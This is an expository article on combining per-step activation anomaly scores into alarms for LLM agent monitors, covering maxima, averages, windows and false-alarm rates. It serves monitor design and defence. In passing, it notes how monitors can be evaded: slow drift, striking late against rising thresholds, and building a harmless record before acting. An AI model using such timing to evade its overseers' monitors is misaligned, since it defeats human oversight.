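# Combining per-step activation anomaly scores over long LLM agent episodes

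## Step scores, episodes and the two kinds of error

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly calls a large language model to carry out a task. At each call, the model receives the task, the conversation so far and the results of earlier actions, and it responds with the next action, such as a database query, a file edit or a message to a customer. The surrounding software carries out the action, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. A step is one model call and the action it produces. An episode is all the steps an agent takes on one task, and it may last three steps or several hundred.

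Agents sometimes fail without any error message, and attackers can hijack them through the text they read, so operators run monitors alongside them. Many monitors check the transcript, but the ones discussed here use the model's internal activations. At every step, they compute a step score, which measures how far the activations are from normal behaviour. An episode of eighty steps yields eighty step scores, from which the operator must make a single decision about whether to stop the agent. An aggregation rule combines the scores seen so far into one statistic, which the monitor compares with a threshold. A rule that reacts to every odd step will stop many healthy episodes, but waiting for more evidence lets bad episodes run longer.

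### From a hidden state to a number

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. After every layer, each token has a hidden state, or activation, which is a vector of several thousand numbers (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 32 layers). The vector at the last token of the prompt matters most for a monitor because it draws on all the text before it and the model uses it to compute the beginning of its next action.

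In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) study agents in τ-bench, a test environment where an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or a shop. They read the final-layer hidden state at the last prompt token because every step has one, whatever the agent goes on to write. Averaging over the generated tokens would have mixed the state at the moment of decision with the wording of the action. The agent already computes this hidden state, so the monitor needs no extra model call.

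Next comes the reference set, the trusted episodes that define "normal". Naagarajan and Streif use successful runs, which an operator can often recognise afterwards from the outcome. From the steps of these runs they compute, for each of the d coordinates, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. For a new step t with hidden state h_t, they subtract the mean from each coordinate and divide by that coordinate's standard deviation. Squaring these standardised deviations, averaging them over the d coordinates and taking the root gives the step score:

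z_t = ‖(h_t − μ)/σ‖ / √d

Dividing by σ keeps coordinates that normally vary a lot from dominating the score, and dividing by √d makes scores comparable between models of different width. Each coordinate's squared standardized deviation averages 1 over the reference steps by construction, so a normal step scores near 1.

A little arithmetic shows what kind of change the score picks up. Suppose misbehaviour moves every coordinate by one standard deviation. The mean square then rises from 1 to about 2 and z_t to about 1.41. Now suppose it moves a single coordinate out of 4,096 by ten standard deviations. That adds 100/4,096, or 0.024, to the mean square, and z_t hardly stirs. So the score suits changes that spread over many coordinates, and in these agents the change does seem to spread. Naagarajan and Streif searched for individual learned features that separate failed from successful τ-bench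 runs, and the best one reached an AUROC of 0.63 against 0.80 for the full distance. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success; guessing gives 0.5.)

The formula ignores correlations between coordinates, so when a group of coordinates always moves together, it counts the same movement many times. The full Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure in outlier detection, corrects for these correlations, but it needs a covariance matrix, which for 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million distinct entries. A few dozen episodes don't provide enough data to estimate them.

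### Scoring without examples of misbehaviour

A score of this type is "one-class" because its mean, spread and alarm threshold come from normal episodes alone, without labelled failures. Most operators have few labelled failures, and those show only what has gone wrong before. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, describe the aim as catching anomalous behaviour the first time it arises. They trained models to answer correctly when certain names appeared in the prompt and by a faulty rule when other names did, then fitted detectors to trusted answers. In these tests, which used single questions rather than agent episodes, no detector worked across all models and tasks. With Llama 3.1 8B, average AUROC stayed below 0.8 on every non-arithmetic dataset and was often close to chance.

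The direct evidence on agents is somewhat better, but limited. Naagarajan and Streif's activation distance scored 0.787 on 660 τ-bench episodes, 64 of them successful, compared with 0.640 for transcript length. On a smaller set with 21 successes, a classifier they trained on labelled successes and failures did worse than the distance (0.793 against 0.842). They expect that many more labelled successes could reverse this result.

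A one-class score measures how unusual a hidden state is, which is only loosely related to harm. An odd but legitimate request can score high, while a wrong action that leaves the hidden state close to its usual values will score low. Among failures with no tool error anywhere in the run, AUROC fell to 0.624.

When Naagarajan and Streif included failed runs in the reference set, up to 30% of it, AUROC did not fall. Their explanation is that most steps of a failed run look normal, so they barely change the reference mean and spread. So the monitor usually has to detect a few bad steps among many good ones.

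### Two variants, and what each of them combines

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, use a related distance in multi-agent systems, where several agents exchange messages and one compromised agent can mislead the others. They scale each hidden state to length one and average the scaled states of known-normal agents into a prototype, μ_normal. The score of agent i in round t is

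δ_i(t) = 1 − ⟨h_i(t)/‖h_i(t)‖, μ_normal⟩

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. The score is small when the hidden state points the same way as the prototype and grows as the two directions part. Xu and colleagues read the hidden state at the last generated token, so the score exists only after the agent has written its response. They set the threshold on validation data with labelled compromised agents, which means that attack examples do enter their method, through the threshold though not through the prototype.

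Their monitor runs at every round but compares each distance with the threshold separately, without combining rounds. Only the prototype carries over. When the agents work in lockstep, each new prototype is 70% the old one and 30% the average of the agents that passed in the previous round. This shifts the point from which the monitor measures distance, but it stores no evidence against any agent. An agent that scores slightly high ten times in a row, but stays below the threshold each time, never triggers an alarm, and its hidden states pull the prototype towards themselves. The reported detection results are strong, with false-positive rates of 0.04 to 0.07, but they measure performance on individual verdicts, not whole episodes.

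A different kind of combining appears in Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*. They take the last prompt token and compute how much its hidden state changes from each layer to the next. Each of these changes receives a standardised distance of the kind above, calibrated on 200 clean examples. With 28 to 48 layers, depending on the model, this gives a list of 28 to 48 distances for one prompt. They standardise the list into a vector z, with mean z̄ over the clean examples, and merge it into a single number:

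D = √((z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄))

Here P is the inverse of the covariance between layers, estimated with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which makes such estimates more stable when data are few. Several layers that each deviate mildly can thus produce a high D together. D is computed once, before the model emits its first token. On two of the four models tested, it cut the average success rate of backdoor attacks (hidden triggers planted in training) to below 1%, while wrongly blocking about 15% of clean prompts. An agent monitor could compute D at every step, but it would still need a way to combine the values over time.

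### Reviewing a finished episode, interrupting a running one

A monitor can score episodes after the agent has finished, so that people know which ones to inspect, or it can raise an alarm while the agent is still acting.

Naagarajan and Streif score each episode after it finishes, using its largest z_t, on the reasoning that a run is only as normal as its least normal step. Their own comparison with other rules shows that the maximum is often not the best choice. They recommend using the score to rank runs for human review, a modest use that suits the error rates they report. A version that adds a text distance and a tool-error flag to the activation distance catches 63% of failures while flagging 10% of good runs. If 50 of 1,000 episodes fail, the monitor flags about 32 of the failures and 95 good runs, so about three in four alarms are false. If only 10 fail, it flags about 6 failures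 and 99 good runs. That many false alarms may be tolerable in a review queue, but probably not if every flag halted a working agent.

An alarm raised during an episode can depend only on the scores so far, not on how long the episode will last or whether the scores will settle down again. It cannot be withdrawn once the agent has stopped. Its timing also matters, which AUROC over finished episodes does not measure.

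### Onset, delay and false alarms

The terms used here come from quickest change detection, the branch of statistics that deals with such alarms. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) defines them for a related problem, finding the point in a generated text where a model starts making things up. The definitions apply unchanged to agent episodes, but the paper's measurements are not evidence about activation distances or agent steps, because it scores single tokens using text features, an entailment model and token probabilities.

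The onset, θ, is the first step at which the agent's behaviour is no longer normal. In a normal episode, θ is infinite. If the alarm sounds at step τ, the detection delay is τ − θ. Itkin counts an alarm before the onset as zero delay, so a monitor that sounds at step 1 of every episode has an average delay of zero. The average delay is therefore meaningful only at a stated level of false alarms.

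There are three ways to state the false-alarm level. The step false-alarm rate is the probability that a normal step exceeds the threshold. The episode false-alarm rate is the probability that a normal episode raises at least one alarm. The average run length (ARL) is the mean number of normal steps until a false alarm. For a fixed threshold and independent steps, the ARL is one divided by the step false-alarm rate, so a rate of 0.01 means an ARL of 100.

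These figures sound alike but differ greatly in practice. The generated texts in Itkin's data have about 120 tokens, and he notes that a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per text would require a rate near 0.0001 per token. If an agent's normal episodes last 50 steps, an ARL of 100 means one false alarm for every two normal episodes on average. A figure of "1% false alarms" in a paper on agent monitoring is therefore unclear unless the paper says whether the rate is per step or per episode.

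Onset is harder to pin down in agents than you would expect from its definition. Naagarajan and Streif replayed failed τ-bench runs to find the point of no return, the earliest database change after which the goal was out of reach. Only 66 of 596 failures had one. In the rest, the agent gave up while the goal was still reachable. By convention, the label in those runs is placed where the agent gave up, at or near the end of the episode, which leaves almost no steps over which to measure a delay. The point of no return is also not the same as the onset. In one run, the agent requested an exchange for an order number it had never looked up. The hidden state was already far from normal at that step, but the database rejected the request and no damage followed.

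The point of no return sets a deadline for the alarm. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file at step 12, an alarm at step 13 may limit further damage but cannot bring the file back. A score read at the last prompt token is available before the agent writes its action, so the software can hold that action. A score read at the last generated token is available only after the action is written, so the software can hold the action only if it checks the score before carrying the action out.

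### Delay when the monitor misses most cases

Some onsets never lead to an alarm, so they have no delay to average. Leaving them out makes a monitor that catches only the easy cases look better than it is. When Itkin's best detectors catch an onset, they react within 11 to 13 tokens, but they catch under a third of onsets, and what he calls the "recall-honest" delay is 56 to 66 tokens.

Censored delays are one way to include missed episodes in the average detection delay. When an episode ends without an alarm, its delay is unknown but longer than the number of steps from onset to end. The censored average uses that number as the delay and covers every episode that had an onset. Suppose ten episodes each run for 40 more steps after the onset. Monitor A catches three of them after 2 steps and misses seven. Monitor B catches nine after 8 steps and misses one. A looks four times as fast if the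 average covers only detected episodes, but the censored averages are (3×2 + 7×40)/10 = 28.6 steps for A and (9×8 + 1×40)/10 = 11.2 for B.

The correction is incomplete because the true delay of a missed case would have been longer than the number entered for it. The correction also depends on episode length. If an onset comes two steps before the end, the delay entered for it is at most two steps, however badly the monitor does. Reports should therefore give the share of onsets caught alongside the average delay.

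### Three shapes of anomaly

The fastest detection rule depends on how the scores change after the onset. A spike is one extreme step, a sustained shift is a lasting rise that may be small, and a slow drift is a gradual rise. The invented series below all start with the same four normal steps, and the onset is at step 5.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
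| Spike | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Sustained shift | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Slow drift | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

If the monitor raises an alarm whenever a single score exceeds 1.5, it catches the spike immediately, catches the drift at step 10, five steps after it begins, and never catches the sustained shift. Ten-step averages rank the episodes differently, with the shift highest at 1.22, then the drift at 1.18 and the spike at 1.13. In the drifting series, the score at the onset is 1.1, the same as at step 3, which is normal, so no rule could recognise the onset from that score alone.

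Little is known about how often each shape occurs in real agents. Naagarajan and Streif report that a single give-up step dominates in their customer-service runs, which is a spike, while a wrong answer in arithmetic tasks mildly disturbs several steps. Lasting misbehaviour need not keep scores high. Itkin cites work by Snel and colleagues, who found that the first token of a hallucinated passage was far easier to detect (AUROC near 0.8) than the tokens after it (near 0.5). An attacker would choose slow drift, and Xu and colleagues list attacks that shift activations gradually as an open problem for their monitor.

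## The running maximum and how false alarms accumulate

The simplest aggregation rule keeps the highest step score so far. At step t, the running maximum is

M_t = max(z_1, z_2, …, z_t)

and the monitor raises an alarm when M_t exceeds a threshold c. At every step it compares the new score with the stored maximum and keeps the larger of the two, so it has to remember only one number per episode.

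M_t first exceeds c at the first step whose own score exceeds c, because it changes only when a new score is higher than all earlier ones. A running maximum with a fixed threshold is therefore the same monitor as one that checks each step separately and raises an alarm at the first score above c. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) relies on this equivalence for verifier scores, which are ratings that a second model gives to the agent's work after each action. Many monitors that appear to have no aggregation rule are using the maximum. Xu and colleagues' round-by-round check, taken over a whole run, is one example.

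### What the maximum keeps and what it discards

The maximum suits spikes because it reacts to one immediately, even after five hundred normal steps, when an average over the whole episode would hardly move. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses a maximum over tokens so that the harmless text in a long context doesn't dilute a short harmful passage. Its probes are classifiers trained to find harmful content in the activations of Google's Gemini models. They produce supervised scores on tokens rather than distances on agent steps, but averaging dilutes both in the same way.

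Under the running maximum M_t, several mild anomalies count for no more than the largest of them. Suppose the step scores are rescaled so that normal steps follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A normal step then scores 2 or above about 2.3% of the time. If steps are independent, ten in a row would score that high by chance less than once in 10¹⁶ attempts, so such a run is overwhelming evidence that something has changed. But if all ten score exactly 2, M_t stays at 2 from the first to the tenth. A healthy episode of 50 steps typically has a maximum of about 2.2, so this episode would rank as more normal than most healthy episodes of that length.

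A small sustained shift eventually triggers the alarm, but only when a single score happens to cross the threshold. If misbehaviour raises every score by one standard deviation and the threshold is 3.08, each step has a 1.9% chance of crossing it, so the average wait is over fifty steps. The slightly raised scores before the crossing contribute nothing to the alarm. CUSUM, described later, adds up these small excesses.

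The running maximum also never decreases. If a customer opens with an odd but legitimate request and step 2 scores 2.9, M_t stays at 2.9 or above until the episode ends. This does no harm to a live alarm with a fixed threshold c, because each new score still has to cross c by itself. It matters when people rank finished episodes by their maxima, because a single freak score then determines an episode's rank. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), which scores agent steps by the size of a vector of three estimated quantities, rejects the maximum for this reason and uses the 95th percentile. If a reviewer dismisses an alarm and lets the agent continue, M_t is still above the threshold, so the operator has to reset it or the monitor will keep sounding.

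The maximum is also useful because the step that set it gives a reviewer a place to start reading. Naagarajan and Streif tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama agent. The highest-scoring step matched the labelled point of failure in 53% of failed airline runs and 12% of failed retail runs, while always choosing the last step was right in 88% of the airline runs and 96% of the retail runs. The comparison is harsh because most of those labels are placed at the end by convention, but the highest-scoring step is still at best a hint about where the run failed.

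### From a step rate to an episode rate

Suppose each normal step exceeds the threshold with probability p. A step stays below it with probability 1 − p, and n independent steps all stay below it with probability (1 − p)^n. The episode false-alarm rate is what remains:

R = 1 − (1 − p)^n

When np is small, R is close to np. As np grows, R rises more slowly than np and approaches 1, because an episode with several false alarms counts only once.

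Steps of one episode are rarely independent, but some limits hold regardless. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives them for monitors that read agents' activations with supervised probes:

p ≤ R ≤ min(1, np)

R is at least p, because an alarm at the first step is enough to flag the episode, and at most np, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. R equals p if all steps cross the threshold together or not at all. It equals np if no two steps in an episode ever both cross it, which is possible only when np is at most 1. In Gao's data, the n opportunities for an alarm are ten attempts at the same task, not ten steps, but the same algebra applies.

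With p = 5%, the episode rate in these cases is:

| Opportunities for an alarm | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cross together | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Independent | 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |
| Never two together | 5% | 25% | 50% | 100% |

So a per-step false alarm rate p of 5% is compatible with an episode false alarm rate R anywhere from 5% to 100% in 20-step episodes. Testing more steps would only make the estimate of p more precise. To learn R, the operator has to count how many whole episodes have false alarms or know how the steps depend on each other.

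Published methods differ in whether they control the false-alarm rate per step or per episode. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) sets its threshold at a high quantile of the step scores in calibration runs, which guarantees a false-positive rate of α per step. A per-step rate is reasonable for this method because it looks for the bad steps in runs that have already failed. If the same threshold were used as a live alarm with α = 5%, and steps were independent, it would stop nearly two thirds of healthy 20-step episodes. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) use a per-episode rate for verifier signals, defining the false-alarm risk as the probability that any step of a safe sequence crosses the threshold. Xu and colleagues' per-verdict rates of 0.04 to 0.07 would compound to between 34% and 52% over ten independent rounds.

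Even accurate probabilities at each step can produce many false alarms over a run. Sadhuka and colleagues tested a rule that stops a run if the verifier's estimated probability of success ever falls below a threshold α. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several pieces of evidence, the rule flagged 60% of successful runs at α = 0.4. Recalibrating the scores did not reliably bring the false alarm rate below α. They point out that calibration concerns a different quantity. If a verifier is well calibrated, 5% of the runs it scores at 0.05 go on to succeed. This doesn't determine how often a successful run scores that low at some step, and each extra step gives it another chance to do so.

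*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) shows how much the quality of individual verdicts matters when a single flagged step fails a whole chain of reasoning. Language models judged the chains one step at a time. Claude Fable 5 passed 96.7% of the sound chains, while DeepSeek V4 Flash passed only 17.8%. If the chains had ten steps and the errors were independent, the false alarm rates per step would be about 0.3% and 16%. Accumulation may not explain the whole gap, because the judges also could not see later steps, which probably hurt their performance. They judged text, so the figures are not evidence about activation distances.

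### Fifty steps and five hundred

To choose a threshold for a given episode rate, the operator turns the formula round. For a rate R over n independent steps, the step rate must be

p = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n)

With R = 5% and n = 50, p is 0.00103. A standard normal score exceeds 3.08 with that probability, so c = 3.08. For n = 500, p is 0.000103 and c = 3.71.

Suppose an operator calibrates on 50-step episodes, sets c = 3.08 and then gives the agent tasks that take 500 steps. A 500-step episode consists of ten 50-step blocks, each with a 0.95 probability of no false alarm. The probability of no false alarm in any of the ten is 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60, so about 40% of healthy 500-step episodes raise a false alarm, even if the model and its hidden states have not changed.

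The correction of 0.63 standard deviations for episodes ten times as long assumes a normal distribution far into the tail, and real activation distances may not follow one there. If the tail instead fell exponentially, by a factor of e per standard deviation, the threshold would have to rise by 2.3 standard deviations (ln 10). The operator also has to estimate the tail from data. Fewer than one normal step in 9,700 exceeds the 500-step threshold of 3.71, but a reference set of 64 successful episodes with 20 steps each has only 1,280 steps. Setting that threshold therefore requires assuming the shape of the distribution at scores nobody has observed.

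### Why the maximum keeps growing

The threshold has to rise with n because the maximum itself does. For large x, the probability that a standard normal score exceeds x is roughly

e^(−x²/2) / (x√(2π))

Among n scores, about n times this many lie above x. The largest score usually sits near the level where that expected number is 1, since above it there is probably nothing and below it there are probably several scores. Ignoring the slowly changing denominator leaves n·e^(−x²/2) = 1, and solving for x gives x = √(2 ln n). The denominator pulls the true value somewhat lower, as the exact medians show:

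| Steps in a normal episode | 10 | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √(2 ln n) | 2.15 | 2.80 | 3.53 | 4.13 |
| Median of the maximum | 1.50 | 2.20 | 2.99 | 3.64 |
| Threshold for a 5% episode rate | 2.57 | 3.08 | 3.71 | 4.26 |

The running maximum grows more slowly as an episode lengthens, but it never stops growing, so a healthy agent that runs long enough will trigger a false alarm at any fixed threshold.

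### Dependence between steps

Positive correlation between scores usually slows the accumulation of false alarms, because high scores cluster in the same episodes or in neighbouring steps. Neighbouring steps of an agent probably resemble each other, because the model rereads most of the same text at each call. In an extreme case where each score stayed unchanged for five steps before the next independent draw, a 500-step episode would have only 100 separate chances of a false alarm, and the threshold of 3.08 would produce false alarms in 9.75% of episodes instead of 40%.

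Correlation can also come from differences between tasks. Suppose steps are independent within an episode, but the per-step false-alarm rate q varies between tasks and averages p. The probability that an episode has no false alarms is then the average of (1 − q)^n over tasks. Because (1 − q)^n is a convex function of q, this average is at least (1 − p)^n, so R is at most 1 − (1 − p)^n, its value when all steps are independent with rate p.

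The reduction in false alarms can be uneven across tasks. Suppose 90% of normal episodes never cross the threshold, while the other 10%, all on an unfamiliar type of task, cross it at 1% of their steps. The average rate is then 0.1% per step. If steps were independent at that rate, 39% of 500-step episodes would raise a false alarm, but only 9.9% actually do. However, 99% of the episodes on the unfamiliar task raise one, so the monitor blocks the agent almost every time someone needs that task done.

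Dependence between steps can also raise the false alarm rate per episode. Suppose every healthy 50-step episode contains exactly one odd-looking step, such as a payment, at a position that varies between episodes. The false alarm rate per step is only 2%, yet every episode raises an alarm.

Operators can protect against such cases by setting p to 5% divided by n. Because the episode rate can't exceed np, this keeps it at or below 5% under any dependence. It raises the threshold only slightly, from 3.08 to 3.09 for 50 steps and from 3.71 to 3.72 for 500. When correlation is strongly positive, however, the false-alarm rate falls far below 5% and the threshold is higher than it needs to be. Operators can avoid that by setting the threshold from the maxima of whole normal episodes, as a later section describes.

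All of this assumes that every step has the same false-alarm rate p. If normal scores rise as the conversation grows, later steps produce more false alarms than earlier ones, and the upper limit is the sum of the per-step rates instead of np.

### Making the threshold depend on length

Raising the threshold with episode length, from 3.08 at 50 steps to 3.71 at 500, gives short and long episodes the same false-alarm rate but weakens detection in the long ones. For example, if the score of a single bad step has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, it has a 47% chance of exceeding the 50-step threshold but only a 24% chance of exceeding the 500-step threshold.

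The operator of a live monitor also doesn't know in advance how long an episode will be. If the software cuts agents off after 500 steps, the operator can use a threshold of 3.71 throughout. Episodes that finish within 50 steps then have a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, a tenth of what the operator was willing to accept, and the monitor still catches the bad step only 24% of the time.

The threshold can also rise during the episode, so that the step rates never add up to more than the permitted total. One such schedule gives step t a rate of 0.05 × 6/(π²t²). The sum of 1/t² over all t is π²/6, so the total never exceeds 5%, however long the episode lasts. By the upper limit above, the chance of a false alarm is then at most 5% under any dependence between steps. The threshold is about 1.9 at step 1, 4.2 at step 50 and 5.2 at step 500. The same bad step would trigger the alarm with a probability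 of 87%, 11% and 1.5% respectively, so an attacker who can choose when to strike would wait. A schedule whose rates fall more slowly delays this drop in detection but can't prevent it, since step rates with a finite sum must shrink towards zero.

### Long episodes that look anomalous

The growth of the maximum also distorts comparisons between finished episodes. Suppose one healthy episode has 50 steps and another has 500, and all 550 scores are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each score is equally likely to be the largest, so the longer episode has the higher maximum with probability 500/550, or about 0.91, whatever the shape of the distribution. If the failures in a test set all had 500 steps and the successes all had 50, the maximum would reach an AUROC of about 0.91 without detecting any difference between the hidden states of failed and successful runs.

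Smaller differences in length also matter. With 30 steps in every failure and 20 in every success, length alone yields 30/(30 + 20) = 0.60. When failures are shorter than successes, the bias lowers the monitor's score. In one of Naagarajan and Streif's test sets, 14 of the 34 failed airline runs have only one step, which is often too few for their maximum to exceed those of longer successful runs.

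Episode length can strongly predict failure. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied robot policies and found that the number of times the robot replanned separated failed from successful episodes with an AUROC of 0.999. They therefore compared their detectors, which measure disagreement between proposed actions rather than activation distance, on the first five replanning steps of each episode. For Naagarajan and Streif's agents, the number of steps alone gives 0.716, so part of the 0.787 they report for the maximum may reflect length.

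A reviewer who wants to keep whole episodes can replace each maximum with the share of normal episodes of the same length that have a lower maximum. If scores are independent and standard normal, a maximum of 3.0 exceeds the maximum of 93% of 50-step episodes but only 51% of 500-step episodes. This removes the effect of episode length on the score, including any part of it that was informative. Agents that loop or retry without progress run long, and in those cases the number of steps is a warning sign. The operator can add it as a separate signal with its own weight.

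## Averages, top-k scores and sliding windows

The running maximum depends only on the highest score so far, so ten mildly raised steps barely change it, whereas an average reflects all ten. Averaging several scores largely cancels their random variation but keeps any rise they share, so it can reveal a shift too small to see in any single score. However, one extreme step raises an average less than it raises the maximum.

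The table lists five rules of this kind for an episode of n steps. As before, the step scores are rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on normal steps. The highest score in the episode is z₍₁₎, the second highest is z₍₂₎, and so on.

| Rule | Formula | What the monitor stores | Anomaly it suits | Use during the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode mean | (z_1 + … + z_n)/n | A sum and a count | A shift that lasts most of the episode | Only as the mean so far |
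| Mean of the k largest | (z₍₁₎ + … + z₍ₖ₎)/k | k scores | Several high steps, adjacent or scattered | Yes, from step k |
| Last score | z_n | One score | A failure visible at the end | No |
| Maximum of rolling means | max over t of (z_{t−w+1} + … + z_t)/w | The last w scores and the maximum | A shift about w steps long | Yes, from step w |
| Maximum of an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) | max over t of E_t, where E_t = αz_t + (1 − α)E_{t−1} | E_t and the maximum | A recent shift, short if α is large, long if α is small | Yes, from step 1 |

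### How the rules behave

A monitor can compute the mean of the steps so far at any point, but the mean is noisier early in an episode. Over n independent normal steps, it has a standard deviation of 1/√n. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, about 13% of healthy five-step episodes would raise an alarm, compared with 0.02% of healthy 50-step episodes. A live alarm on the running mean therefore needs a threshold that starts high and falls as steps accumulate. The maximum has the opposite bias, because a fixed threshold raises more false alarms in longer episodes.

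The mean of the k largest scores lies between the maximum (k = 1) and the mean of all n scores (k = n). After the first k steps it never falls, because a new score replaces the lowest of the top k only if it is higher. The order of the steps doesn't matter, so odd actions spread twenty steps apart give the same value as the same actions in a row, if their scores are the same.

The choice of k affects how well a top-k average detects an anomaly spread over many steps. Suppose ten steps of a 50-step episode score exactly 2 and no step scores higher. The three largest scores then average 2.0, barely above the 1.9 typical of a healthy episode of that length. The ten largest also average 2.0, but in a healthy episode they average only about 1.4. With a fixed k, the average still grows with episode length, as the maximum does. The ten largest of 500 normal scores, for example, average about 2.4.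 Averaging a fixed share of the steps, such as the top fifth, avoids this growth, but the monitor then has to keep every score.

The last score is available only once the episode ends. Checking the newest score at every step would be equivalent to using the running maximum. The last score can catch an agent that hands back an unfinished task, but it will probably miss one that leaks a password at step 10 and then closes the conversation normally.

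A rolling mean covers the latest w steps, known as the window. At each step, the monitor adds the newest score to its sum and subtracts the one that has just left the window. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) covers every step so far, giving the newest score weight α, the one before it α(1 − α), the one before that α(1 − α)², and so on. Its starting value, E_0, should equal the mean score on normal steps. If E_0 is 0 and the scores are raw activation distances, which lie near 1 on normal steps, the first few steps will look more normal than they are.

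*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) compares these two kinds of memory for tracking a classifier's accuracy over a stream of data. A sliding window drops old items abruptly, so the measured accuracy jumps when a burst of errors leaves the window. Exponential weighting reduces the influence of old items gradually. Its memory is about 1/α steps, where α is the weight on the newest item, which gives two steps for α = 0.5 and ten for α = 0.1.

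### Choosing the window length

If scores are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the mean of a ten-step window has a standard deviation of 1/√10, or 0.32. Misbehaviour that raises every score by 1 also raises the window mean by 1 once all ten steps come after the onset. That is a rise of 3.2 standard deviations for the mean, compared with 1 for a single score. A spike of 4 standard deviations in one score, with the other nine normal, raises the window mean by 0.4, which is only 1.3 of the mean's standard deviations.

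More generally, suppose an anomaly raises m successive scores by δ. A window of w steps stands out by δ√w if it is shorter than the anomaly and by δm/√w if it is longer. The first expression rises with w and the second falls, so the best window is as long as the anomaly. A rise of 1 that lasts ten steps stands out by 2.2 in a five-step window, 3.2 in a ten-step window and 1.6 in a 40-step window.

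The next table compares several rules by the average rise in each statistic, measured in that statistic's standard deviations. It assumes independent steps and a long normal stretch before the onset.

| Statistic | Standard deviation on normal steps | Lone spike of 4 | Lasting shift of 1, after 5 steps | After 10 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 1.00 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
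| EWMA, α = 0.5 | 0.58 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| EWMA, α = 0.18 | 0.31 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Rolling mean, w = 10 | 0.32 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Rolling mean, w = 40 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 6.3 |

An EWMA with α = 0.18 is about as noisy as a ten-step window, since its variance on normal steps is α/(2 − α), or about 1/10. It reacts more strongly to a fresh spike and to the first few steps of a shift, because it gives recent scores the most weight. By step 10 of a shift, the ten-step window reacts more strongly, because the EWMA still gives some weight to scores from before the shift. The 40-step window is the most sensitive to a lasting shift, but after ten bad steps it is only 1.6 standard deviations above normal, so it is too slow if the agent can do serious damage within ten steps.

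Averaging also helps detect slow drift, with some lag. If the expected score rises by 0.1 per step, it reaches 2.0 at the twentieth step of the drift. The ten-step mean is then only 1.55, because it includes earlier, lower scores, but this is 4.9 times its standard deviation. A 20-step window does slightly worse, at 4.7, because it includes the low scores from the start of the drift.

A ten-step window can't produce a full average before step 10, and many customer-service runs end sooner. Before then, the monitor can average the t scores it has and scale the alarm threshold to that mean's standard deviation, 1/√t. If it applied the ten-step threshold to the mean of the first two or three scores, it would raise too many early alarms.

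### Correlated steps make averages noisier

These standard deviations are correct only if the scores are independent. When neighbouring scores are similar, averaging cancels less of their random error. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring steps, 0.25 between steps two apart, and continues to halve with each additional step. The ten-step mean then has a standard deviation of 0.51 instead of 0.32, so a lasting shift of 1 equals 2.0 standard deviations instead of 3.2.

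The effect on false alarms is larger. If an operator assumes steps are independent and sets the threshold so that one normal window in 10,000 exceeds it, about one in 100 will exceed it under this correlation. Clustering can therefore increase an episode's false alarms under an average, although it usually reduces them under the maximum. The mean and spread of single steps aren't enough to determine how noisy the window mean is, so an operator should measure that noise on windows from normal episodes.

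### Late onsets and long averages

The whole-episode mean works best when the agent misbehaves from the first step, for instance because someone has tampered with its standing instructions. If every score in a 50-step episode shifts by 1, the mean shifts by 7.1 of its standard deviations, more than double the figure for a ten-step window.

A late onset is much harder to detect with the episode mean. Take a 500-step episode in which the last 20 steps score 2 above normal. The episode mean rises by 0.08, which is 1.8 times its standard deviation of 0.045. The mean of a ten-step window within those 20 steps rises by 6.3 times its standard deviation.

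A running mean also has this problem when used as a live alarm, and the problem gets worse the longer the agent has behaved well. After 50 normal steps, a shift of 1 takes 27 bad steps to lift the running mean by three of its standard deviations. After 500 normal steps, it takes 72. An attacker could therefore delay the alarm by building up a long harmless record before acting. The ten-step window needs ten bad steps in either case, because it averages only the last ten scores.

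### The false-alarm cost of scanning

With the maximum of rolling means, false alarms accumulate over the episode as they did in the previous section, because each new window is another chance for one. A 500-step episode contains 491 ten-step windows. To keep the episode false-alarm rate at or below 5%, the operator can allow each window a rate of 0.05/491. The threshold is then 3.71 standard deviations of the window mean, or an average score of 1.17. This threshold is stricter than necessary because neighbouring windows share nine of their ten scores.

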